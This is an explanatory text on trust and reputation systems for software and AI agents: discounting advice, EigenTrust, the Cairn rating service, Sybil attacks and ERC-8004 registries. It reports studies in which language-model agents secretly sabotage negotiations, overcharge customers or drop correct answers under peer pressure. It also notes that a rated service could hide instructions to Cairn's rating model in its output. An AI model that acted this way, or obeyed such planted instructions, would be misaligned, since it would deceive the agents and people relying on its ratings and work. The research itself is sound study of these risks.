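Researchers disagree about which number to use for trust in an adviser when discounting its advice. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope describe one rule that multiplies the advice by the belief in the adviser, which gives an unknown adviser no weight, and another that multiplies it by the adviser's trust value, which gives an unknown adviser half weight. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) listed properties that a discounting rule should have and proposed a family of rules that satisfy them. There is no agreed benchmark for choosing among such rules.

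### Learning how accurate an adviser is

TRAVOS estimates an adviser's accuracy from what happened after its earlier reports. The truster divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal ranges and finds the one containing the trust value implied by the new report. It then collects the past cases in which this adviser gave a report in the same range and the truster went on to deal with the peer it described. The successes and failures in those cases define a beta distribution, and the accuracy ρ is the share of that distribution within the range.

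For the adviser with ten successes to report, the range is 0.8 to 1. If the buyer has followed ten of its earlier reports in that range, and nine of the jobs succeeded, ρ is 0.68. The truster then moves the mean and the standard deviation of the reported curve towards those of the flat curve:

new mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5),

new deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (reported deviation − 0.289).

Finally, it calculates the numbers of successes and failures that would produce a curve with that mean and deviation, and adds these to its totals instead of the reported numbers.

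| What followed the adviser's earlier reports | Accuracy ρ | Ten successes count as | Trust value from the report alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier reports | 0.20 | 0.8 successes, 0.3 failures | 0.58 |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 0.68 | 4.6 successes, 0.5 failures | 0.78 |
| 10 successes | 0.91 | 8.4 successes, 0.3 failures | 0.88 |

TRAVOS counts ten successes reported by an unknown adviser as about one dealing. It also removes most of the advantage of exaggerating. If an adviser with an accuracy of 0.68 claims a million successes, TRAVOS counts them as about 11 successes and one failure.

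Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 20 advisers and 101 suppliers, whose reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Some advisers were accurate, some added random error, and liars reported the opposite of the truth, so that a reliability of 0.9 became 0.1. The truster had never dealt with the suppliers itself. They compared their method with the beta reputation system, which ignored reports far from the average. As a baseline, a truster that assumed 0.5 for every supplier would be wrong by 0.25 on average.

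When half of the advisers lied, TRAVOS and the beta reputation system both did better than the baseline. When all of them lied, both did worse, though TRAVOS usually did less badly. Its error fell as the truster gained experience of the advisers, while the beta reputation system's error stayed the same because it did not use that experience. The beta reputation system had a small advantage only when every adviser made random errors and the truster had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Random errors cancel out on average, so ignoring outliers is enough in that case.

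Learning about advisers takes a lot of experience. When half of the advisers lied and a truster had dealt with each of them ten times, combining their advice with its own record worked worse for a time than using its own record alone. This was no longer true at twenty dealings per adviser. A buyer with only a few jobs to place will never have that much experience of its advisers. TRAVOS also assumes that agents do not change over time.

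In *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (2019), Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles retested TRAVOS and several later rivals with ten suppliers and 100 advisers who had each dealt with every supplier about 300 times. They measured the share of the truster's deals that failed before it reached 50 successes. Averaged over 100 random sets of suppliers, the better methods did about equally well. Earlier papers had reported clear winners, but they had used a single fixed set of suppliers, and the choice of set could determine the result.

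Their own much simpler method did as well as the best. It keeps one weight per adviser for each supplier and predicts with the weighted average of the advice. After each deal it multiplies an adviser's weight by exp(−η × error²), where η is a fixed learning rate, about 0.86 with their settings. An adviser that predicted 0.9 before a failure therefore loses half its weight, while one that predicted 0.2 loses about 3%. The method ran about 50 times faster than TRAVOS and did not have to store old reports.

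Almost all the methods did badly against selective lies. When 90% of advisers gave every supplier a terrible report, only about 15% of TRAVOS's deals failed, because the false reports lowered all suppliers equally and the honest minority's reports still determined their ranking. When the same share of advisers smeared only the good suppliers and told the truth about the bad ones, 59% failed, compared with 16% when only 40% of advisers did this. As with a mistaken stereotype, a truster that believes the smears avoids the suppliers whose performance would disprove them. HABIT, a more elaborate statistical model, coped far better with selective smears but did worse than the other methods in every other test.

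### Advisers with a slant or different standards

Discounting wastes information if an adviser is wrong in a predictable way. An adviser that always reports the opposite of the truth is as useful as an honest one, once the truster knows. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes (2000) had already proposed that agents gradually learn how to read each adviser's subjective recommendations. Haghpanah and desJardins (2012), in *PRep*, gave a method for doing so. They describe an optimistic adviser by the probability ω that it reports a failure as a success, and a pessimistic adviser by the probability of the reverse. For an optimist,

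true successes = (reported successes − ω × jobs) / (1 − ω).

Suppose an adviser reports 40% of failures as successes, and two translators have each done 100 jobs for it. It reports 82 successes for a poor translator that had 70, and 99 for a good one that had 98.

| How the buyer treats the report | Poor translator | Good translator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes it | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Discounts it, trusting the adviser at 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
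| Corrects for the slant | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The buyer accepts the poor translator if it takes the adviser's reports at face value, and rejects both translators if it discounts them. Only correcting the reports leads to the right decision on both. Correction also works for an honest adviser with stricter standards, such as one that counts late deliveries as failures when the buyer does not mind them. It does not help with an adviser that praises everyone, because those reports do not distinguish good peers from poor ones.

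The truster estimates an adviser's bias by comparing the adviser's report on a peer with its own experience of that peer. It keeps a probability for each of 15 types of adviser, from strongly pessimistic through honest to strongly optimistic. This works only if the peer sometimes fails, because optimistic and honest advisers give the same report on a peer that never fails. In one test, the method classed about 28 of 100 advisers as honest when only about 7 should have been. The translation buyer would therefore need a lot of experience with a poor translator before it could spot an optimistic adviser, which is expensive.

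In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with ten advisers, about 40% of them honest, PRep's average error in judging a peer's competence was 0.043, compared with 0.078 for TRAVOS. The truster's payoff per round was about 9% higher with PRep. The difference in error disappeared once the truster had dealt with the peer directly about 30 times. Haghpanah and desJardins also assume that an adviser slants every report in the same way, so a translator that is honest about most of its competitors and smears only its closest rival would mislead their method too.

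### References supplied by the peer

A peer can present references signed by its past customers, so the truster does not have to find advisers. FIRE, a trust model from 2006, uses such references. The truster can check them easily, but the peer chooses which ones to show.

Suppose a translator has had ten customers and shows a buyer three favourable references. A poor translator will have at least three satisfied customers out of ten 99.8% of the time, so the references are almost no evidence of its quality. If the buyer had picked the three customers at random, three successes would multiply the odds that the translator is good by 2.7. The buyer can get the same benefit by asking for references from the translator's last ten customers, including the dissatisfied ones, if it can check that none are missing. Selected references do still show that the translator has done some work under its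 present name, if the customers are real.

References also go out of date. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes point out that when the subject of a certificate carries it, the issuer cannot easily tell who will see it, or warn them when it no longer applies. An adviser that answers requests directly can notify the agents that asked.

### Language models that give in to their peers

The formulas above assume that an agent calculates how much to trust each peer, but an agent built on a language model may simply read other agents' opinions and then answer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, such models gave little weight to which peer had been reliable. Other experiments show that they often abandon correct answers when peers disagree.

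*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading what its peers had supposedly said. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the peers' wrong one on MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

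| Peers' answers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority with one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Peers that claimed to be certain persuaded the models less than peers that only stated an answer, and peers that gave a one-line reason persuaded them slightly more. Some of the answers the models abandoned were lucky guesses. But of the MMLU answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, it still abandoned about 15% when it faced four.

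A model can be right to give in to its peers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right 80% of the time, and each of four peers is right 60% of the time. If the peers judge independently and all disagree with the model, the odds are about 5 to 4 in their favour, so it should switch. If they all repeat one source, the odds are 4 to 1.5 in favour of the model's own answer. The models in these tests had no information about whether the peers were independent or how reliable they had been, and many switched anyway.

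Wrong peers also did more harm than right ones did good. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six simulated peers. The models changed 15.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones when the peers were divided, and 62.9% when all six were wrong. With six correct peers, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%. This may be partly because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" made models more likely to adopt its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

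Larger models may resist wrong peers better, but the evidence is mixed. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time when all seven peers were wrong, and less with each peer that took their side. Models of up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time, and a single ally did not reduce this. They stopped conforming only when their allies were close to a majority, a pattern that resembles vote counting. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity, but they tested no models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. In their tests, models that knew a subject better conformed less.

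Telling a model to stand firm can also make it reject correct advice. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong and how often it accepted a correction when they were right. The best published remedy they tried, asking the model to reflect before answering, raised the first rate by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU but lowered the second by 15.3. Only working through the question step by step raised both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. It did not help in the same way on GPQA or SimpleQA.

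Agents can also conform by not voicing disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models whether a discussion beats a majority vote over independent answers, based on the agents' individual accuracy and how often they withhold disagreement. Changing the agents' instructions changed how often they withheld it. A truster can avoid the problem by collecting every adviser's report before any adviser sees the other reports.

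Working out its own answer first does not fully protect the truster, since the models that Qu and colleagues tested could still see their own answers when they abandoned them. When advice consists of counts of successes and failures, it is safer for ordinary program code to weigh the reports and pass only the resulting trust value to the model. If the advice is instead opinions about a finished piece of work, the model still has to read them, so how easily it gives in to other agents' opinions directly affects the decision.

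## Computing a public reputation from many reports

Advisers can only describe peers they have met, and a truster usually has only a few advisers. A public reputation system removes that limit by taking reports from any agent that has dealt with a peer. *Reputation assessment*, by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, distinguishes between systems in which a central authority collects the reports and systems in which agents exchange and combine reports themselves.

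A public score saves agents from repeating one another's tests. A buyer that drops a translator at its first failure loses an average of 1.67 on a poor one. If 1,000 buyers each test the same poor translator alone, they lose about 1,670 in total. If the first failure is public, they lose only 1.67 in total, provided the translator doesn't take many jobs at once.

A public score also gives peers a stronger reason to perform well, which Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd call a natural side effect of such systems. In the earlier example, a translator charges 1 for a job that costs 0.75 to do honestly, so it saves 0.75 by sending worthless text. If only the cheated buyer knows, cheating is profitable when the translator expects fewer than three more jobs from that buyer, but if everyone knows, it is profitable only when the translator expects fewer than three more jobs from anyone. This assumes that the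 translator cannot take a new name.

Using one score for everyone hides the context of the reports. Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer (2012) point out in *Personalizing Communication about Trust* that a good reputation shows that a peer generally satisfies other agents, who may not have wanted the same thing as the truster. They consider such scores good enough for online shopping, where buyers' requirements differ little. But suppose a translator has translated 90 simple texts well and failed on six of 10 legal contracts. The translator's score under the beta formula is 95/102 = 0.93, although a buyer with a contract to translate has only about a 40% chance of success.

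The truster also cannot hold raters to account. An adviser that misleads a buyer loses influence over that buyer, but a stranger that leaves a false rating may never need the buyer's trust again. A reputation system therefore has to decide how much one unknown rater can change a score.

### Adding up the ratings

Jøsang and Ismail designed their beta system for a central rating service. After a deal, both parties rate each other, and the service adds up the successes *r* and failures *s* reported for each agent. It then applies the beta formula to these totals to get the agent's score.

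Suppose three customers report eight successes and no failures, ten successes and two failures, and five successes and one failure. The totals are 23 and 3, so the score is 24/28 = 0.86. For human readers, Jøsang and Ismail rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, which turns 0.86 into 0.71 and makes 0 the neutral rating.

The beta formula gives different scores to peers that eBay's method treats as equal. A translator with 100 positive and 20 negative ratings and one with 80 positive and no negative ratings both get 80 points under eBay's method. Their beta scores are 0.83 and 0.99, respectively.

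Forgetting works differently on a public record because busier peers receive more reports. With a forgetting factor of 0.95 per report, the score reflects roughly the last 20 reports, which is about an hour's work for a service with 500 jobs a day. If that service fails 20 times in a row after a long good record, it needs only 26 successes to return to a score of 0.8, which takes 75 minutes. A public system should therefore let reports fade with time, unless its designers expect peers to change after a certain number of jobs.

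Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of each report according to the rater's own reputation. The table shows how much one reported success adds to *r*.

| Rater's own record | Weight of one reported success |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 successes | 1.00 |
| 5 successes | 0.63 |
| 3 successes | 0.50 |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.29 |
| None | 0 |

A newcomer therefore has no influence, which limits what a liar can achieve by joining under new names. But the method assumes that a peer who trades well also judges other peers well, whereas Abdul-Rahman and Hailes kept separate values for the two.

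### EigenTrust: weighting every rater at once

If a rater's weight depends on its reputation, and its reputation depends on other raters, the system has to calculate all the reputations together. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) showed how to do this for file-sharing networks.

Each peer *i* first subtracts its bad dealings with peer *j* from its good ones to get *s*ᵢⱼ. It replaces negative results with 0 and divides by the total, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to 1:

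*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / sum over all *j* of max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0).

Without this division, a malicious peer could give its friends as many points as it liked. A peer's global trust is then the sum of what the others assign to it, with each one's share weighted by that peer's own global trust. If *C* is the table of all the values *c*ᵢⱼ and **t** is the list of global trust values, the algorithm starts with a guess for **t** and repeats

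**t** ← (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ**t** + *a* **p**

until the values stop changing. The list **p** divides a total of 1 among a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's founders, and *a* is the share of trust that returns to them in each round. Peers that trust nobody yet also give their trust to this group.

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, trade with one another. A is pre-trusted, and its good dealings outnumber its bad ones by nine with B and by one with C. B trusts only A. C and D cheat almost everyone and trust only each other. With *a* set to 0.2, the values change as follows.

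| Agent | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| B | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| C | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The values swing because A and B mostly trust each other, but they settle after about twenty rounds. C's single honest job for A gives the colluding pair, C and D, 19% of all the trust. If C had cheated A too, both would have ended with 0. If *a* had been 0, no trust would have returned to A. C and D would then have ended with all of it, because trust would have reached them through C and never left. The algorithm therefore depends on the pre-trusted peers, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that these must not include any member of a malicious group.

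The final values rank agents but are not probabilities, so the translation buyer cannot compare them with its threshold of 0.8. They also favor agents with many transactions. A poor translator with 70 successes and 30 failures has a balance of 40, the same as a good translator with 41 successes and one failure. The buyer could correct this by counting each failure as 4, the buyer's loss from a failure. The poor translator's balance would then be −50, which the formula turns into 0.

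Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, sharing files with a group of malicious ones. Good peers mistakenly passed on a bad file 5% of the time. When 40% of all peers colluded and supplied only bad files, 87% of downloads were bad without the algorithm and about 10% with it. The algorithm also worked when the colluders were in the majority, though the simulation assumed that nobody tampered with the calculation. In the real design, other peers compute each peer's score and settle differences by majority vote, so a group with more than 40% of the network could influence the results.

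Malicious peers did more damage when they supplied some good files. With 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, they did the most damage by supplying good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They needed fewer good files if they divided the work, with some supplying only good files and giving all the trust they earned to partners that supplied only bad ones. About 400 good files then led to 5,000 bad downloads, whereas mixing good and bad files took more than 1,000 good ones. Other peers had no reason to give low ratings to the ones supplying good files, since EigenTrust also assumes that a good supplier is an honest rater.

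Kamvar and colleagues concede that their algorithm does not deal with a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred files. Such a peer is 99% reliable, so a score can protect only trusters who require higher reliability.

### Cairn: ratings that fade

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a public service where AI agents look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them and rate them afterwards. Ratings run from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a written scale describes the levels between. The rater also gives each rating a weight, normally 1 if it used what it is rating and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

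Cairn adds weight × rating to *r* and weight × (1 − rating) to *s*, and both totals halve every three days. It then takes the mean from the beta formula and calculates

confidence = (*r* + *s*) / (*r* + *s* + 3),

score = confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

A single rating of 0 lowers an unrated service's score from 0.50 to 0.46, while the plain beta formula would lower it to 0.33. Ten perfect ratings on one day give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.72 after three days without new ratings and 0.63 after six.

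This lowers Cairn's scores for good services with few customers. A translator needs nine fresh perfect ratings to reach 0.8, compared with three under the beta formula, and about two new ones a day to stay there. With one perfect rating a day, its score would be about 0.70, the true reliability of a poor translator. The system in effect pulls the score towards 0.5 twice, once in the mean and again in the last formula. Because Cairn reports the confidence with each score, a truster can reverse the second step and use its own base rate instead of 0.5. With a base rate of 0.784, the translator that gets one perfect rating a day has a trust value of 0.82.

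Chard and colleagues tested the scoring against simulated agents and averaged the results over 100 runs. The scores of unreliable but honest agents matched their true success rates to within 0.017 on average. Within the simulated period, Cairn detected 95% of the agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Once such an agent's score drops, it receives few requests, so its bad record fades, other agents try it again, and its score falls again.

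Members of colluding groups praised each other and rated everyone else 0. When agents chose peers at random, Cairn recognised these groups while they were a minority, but failed soon after they stopped being one. Agents that rated every peer 0 did almost no harm as a minority, but once they were nearly as numerous as the honest raters, Cairn wrongly flagged almost every honest agent. Cairn has no equivalent of EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, and its raters choose the weight of their own reports, so the majority determines the score.

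The way agents used the scores affected detection even more. The researchers measured detection with F1, which is 1 when a system flags every liar and nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only peers above a minimum score and confidence, because they stopped dealing with low-scoring peers and so stopped producing evidence against them. An agent that avoids liars loses nothing to them, so the low F1 overstates the harm to trusters. But a liar's record then fades back to that of an unrated newcomer.

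### Reputation among language-model agents

A reputation system can only improve behaviour if agents care about their scores and act on those of others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with a game in which one agent can give up *c* so that another gains a larger amount *b*. The two never meet again, and each agent is a giver in one round and a receiver in the next. If others help only those who have always helped, giving costs *c* now and brings *b* in the next round. With future payoffs multiplied by γ, giving is worthwhile when

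γ*b* ≥ *c*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody has a reason to give in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A system in which all agents refuse is also stable, even when their records are public.

In the experiment, the receiver could send everyone a message about the giver, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. The table shows how often agents gave when the game had no known end.

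| Model | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Each figure is the average of only five runs, and the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs. The last four models, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, gave nothing without messages and mostly gave nothing when they knew when the game would end, as the theory predicts. Some of the others gave even when it was not in their interest.

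Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that never gave or sent messages, and the others gave to it less and less as criticism of it spread. With most models, two agents that never gave but praised each other and slandered the rest ended up with less than the honest agents. Replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced giving unless the agents had been told which number was good, and several models did worse even then. A rating scale for AI agents therefore needs a written definition, such as Cairn's.

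In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent describes the other's reputation in words, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay connected to that agent. It can also gossip about the encounter. They tested it in the prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one agent could keep money it had promised to share. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

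| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the effect came from agents' own opinions of past partners, which are closer to direct experience than to a public score. Each of the 20 agents could meet many of the others, so gossip would probably matter more in a large market of strangers.

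Reputation had weaker effects in other experiments. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, it was significantly less effective than repeated play between the same agents. Models cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. If trusters behave like this, a peer with a good record gains by starting over under a new name.

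*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied experts who, like car mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. When the researchers had the experts care about total welfare, reputation made them less likely to do too little work or overcharge, but more likely to do unnecessary work. Dealing with the same customers over 16 rounds did little to restrain dishonest experts, because the customers did not punish them.

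Agents may also fail to use a score that they have calculated correctly. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents negotiate repeatedly while one secretly tries to prevent agreement. Using a version of the beta system in which each kept its own scores, the agents reliably identified the saboteur. But the scores increased the rate of agreement, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents had instructions on how to use them. A designer should therefore either write such instructions or have code apply the threshold.

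### How early leaders keep their lead

Even when every rater is honest, a public score can concentrate work on whichever peer happened to do well first. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 good peers and had everyone download from the highest-scoring one. One peer came to handle nearly every request it could answer, and it was a different peer in each run. When agents instead chose peers with probability proportional to their scores, the busiest peer handled about 8% of requests, and this method kept out bad files as well as always choosing the top scorer did.

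In the translation market, the translator with the highest public score may be a poor one. Suppose newcomers start at 0.5 and buyers always use the translator with the highest score, staying with the current one in a tie. Buyers then leave a translator only when its failures outnumber its successes. A poor translator has a 57% chance of never reaching that point, and a good one has a 98% chance. Because 70% of translators are poor, the market settles permanently on a poor one in 58% of cases and loses 0.50 on every job.

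Starting newcomers at the base rate of 0.784 prevents this, because a poor leader's score eventually falls towards 0.70 and buyers move on. A good translator's score stays above 0.784 about 92% of the time. The higher starting score also helps cheats that change their names, so whoever runs the market has to weigh that risk against the risk of keeping a poor leader.

Software agents can make concentration worse because one agent can take many jobs at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a job market with 100 agents and public beta scores, in which newcomers started at a base rate. The more jobs an agent could do at once, the larger the share that went to those with the best scores. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same and close to 1 when one gets everything, was 0.70 with one type of job. It was 0.24 with 64 types,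 because each type had its own score and agents could specialise. Separate scores for each kind of work therefore reduce concentration as well as the loss of context.

Newcomers need some work before they can earn a score. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a 10% chance of selection for peers with a global trust of 0. In the translation market, a buyer that already uses a good translator would earn about 0.80 a job instead of 0.90 if it did the same. The resulting ratings help every buyer, so each would rather leave the testing to others. If they all do, nobody tests newcomers, so a market may need to require or subsidise testing. Hostile agents can also take up the reserved share by creating many new names, a form of Sybil attack.

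Other designs give newcomers less direct help. *Internet 3.0* (2025) ranks agents by usage and competence with a formula similar to EigenTrust, and proves that an agent with no history always has a score above zero. Among thousands of agents, however, that minimum can be far too small for anyone to choose the newcomer. *Anduin* (2026) bases ratings on payments and gives each buyer personal recommendations from buyers that have paid the same providers it has. A new provider has no rating until one of those buyers has tried it.

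*Holos* (2026), a system for very large numbers of language-model agents, shows that a newcomer can overtake established agents. Its developers added one excellent agent and one weak one halfway through a simulation. Over the next 500 steps, the excellent agent received a much larger share of calls than the established agents, while the weak one received few. For a good newcomer to rise this way, the score must react quickly and the newcomer must receive enough early calls to show its quality.

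Popularity is a poor substitute for such a score. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or with their karma, the site's reputation points (0.02). A second model gave largely similar ratings.

### Missing complaints

Honest raters can also mislead by staying silent. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* recounts Resnick and colleagues' finding that eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that traders returned favours and retaliated against complaints. In Ren and colleagues' energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip among language-model agents was positive, so these agents may have a similar bias even without fear of retaliation.

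Suppose a poor translator satisfies 70 of 100 customers. Every satisfied customer leaves a rating, but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones do. The public record then shows 70 successes and about 7.5 failures, for a score of 0.89. The score exceeds 0.8 whenever fewer than about 58% of dissatisfied customers leave a rating. More ratings do not help, because they make the truster more confident in a wrong score.

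A system that records payments can show how many jobs have no rating. In this example, 22.5% of the poor translator's jobs are unrated, compared with 1.5% of a good translator's. If satisfied customers nearly always leave ratings, a truster can count unrated jobs as failures. To discourage retaliation, the system can also publish both parties' ratings at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's.

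Software can rate every job automatically, which people seldom do. Cairn has an add-on for the programming assistant Claude Code that passes each tool call and part of its result to a small language model, which writes the rating. This catches a service that returns an error, but not a fluent translation that turns out a week later to be wrong. The service could also hide instructions to the rating model in its output, so Cairn's scale gives any such attempt a 0.

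Complaints are harder to find even when raters have written them. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn using descriptions of past tasks and checked whether the service that the agent had used appeared among the first five results. It did so 72% of the time for most services, but only 34% for services with mostly negative ratings. Reports of failure resemble the task description less closely than reports of success do. A truster should therefore look up a peer by name before relying on it, and should not assume that a peer is safe because a search for bad reviews doesn't list it.

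## Fake ratings and how to detect them

Missing complaints can distort a score even when every rater is honest, but a cheat can distort it much further by submitting fake ratings. In a *Sybil attack*, one party operates many identities that appear to be independent agents. John Douceur described the attack in 2002 and argued that a network can almost never rule it out unless a central authority vouches for each identity. Whitewashing also relies on identities being easy to create, but a whitewasher uses them one after another rather than all at once.

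A peer with a short record needs only a few fake ratings to raise its score. Under the beta formula, a poor translator with seven successes and three failures scores 0.67. Ten invented successes raise this to 0.82, above the translation buyer's threshold of 0.8. Fake ratings can also lower a rival's score. Eleven invented failures take a good translator with 49 successes and one failure from 0.96 to 0.79, below the threshold.

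### Which scores can resist fake identities

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a large class of reputation systems cannot resist fake identities. The paper defines a reputation system as a function that takes the full pattern of who rated whom and returns a score for every agent. The function is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on that pattern and not on the agents' names. A plain average of all ratings is symmetric, and so is eBay's count. The function is *Sybilproof* if no agent can use fake identities to catch up with an agent that ranked above it. No symmetric function is Sybilproof unless it gives every agent the same score.

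The proof relies on an attacker's ability to copy the whole network. Suppose translator X ranks below translator Y. X creates one fake identity for every agent in the market and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The ratings now form two identical halves, with nothing to show which is real, so a symmetric function must give the copy of Y the same score as Y. X controls that copy, so one of its identities now ranks as high as Y.

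The proof does not apply to a score calculated from the truster's own position, because the truster knows which identity is its own, and that identity has no links to the copied half. Suppose a buyer trusts an adviser at 0.9 and the adviser trusts translator X at 0.8. The buyer multiplies the values along each chain and uses the highest result, which gives X a score of 0.72. If X adds 1,000 fakes, every chain from the buyer to a fake runs through X, and each further link multiplies the value by at most 1. No fake can score above 0.72, and the fakes' praise cannot raise X's own score. X can gain only by earning the trust of someone the buyer already trusts.

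Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls full personalisation a necessary condition for a Sybilproof system, but it is not sufficient. If a buyer added up the ratings of every agent it could reach, a dishonest agent could link to 1,000 fakes and all their ratings would count. Each truster must also calculate its own scores, and a newcomer with no links has none to use. EigenTrust avoids these problems by starting everyone from the same pre-trusted peers, but every truster then has to accept those peers.

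### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 leaves the choice of score to the truster. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and by October blockchain registries listed more than 550,000 AI agents, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent and its services.
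- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each consists of a number, up to two free-text tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail.
- The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job and forfeit a deposit for a false report, or the agent might supply a cryptographic proof.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) loosened its rules on who may leave a rating before it launched. In the first draft, the serving agent authorised each customer to leave feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live version requires no permission and accepts almost any number, positive or negative. Under the permission rule, a cheat could still have authorised its own fake customers, and a peer could have refused permission to customers that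 seemed likely to complain. But the rule prevented outsiders from smearing a peer they had never dealt with, which anyone can now do.

Ethereum's draft standard *ERC-8004* acknowledges that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents in its registry. The draft aims to make ratings public in a common format and expects others to build systems that judge the raters. A truster that asks the live contract for an average must therefore supply a list of the raters to include.

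### Who writes the ratings

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues examined whether the ratings are fit for use. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of them, so a truster could consult only the ratings.

A new wallet must receive some currency before it can pay transaction fees, so researchers looked for coordinated raters by tracing how their wallets were funded. They traced each rater's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, and followed the chain back to its source. They flagged raters with a common source as candidates for a coordinated campaign, including raters on different blockchains.

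| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

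The second row counts services that agents declare, so the share that work may be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description.

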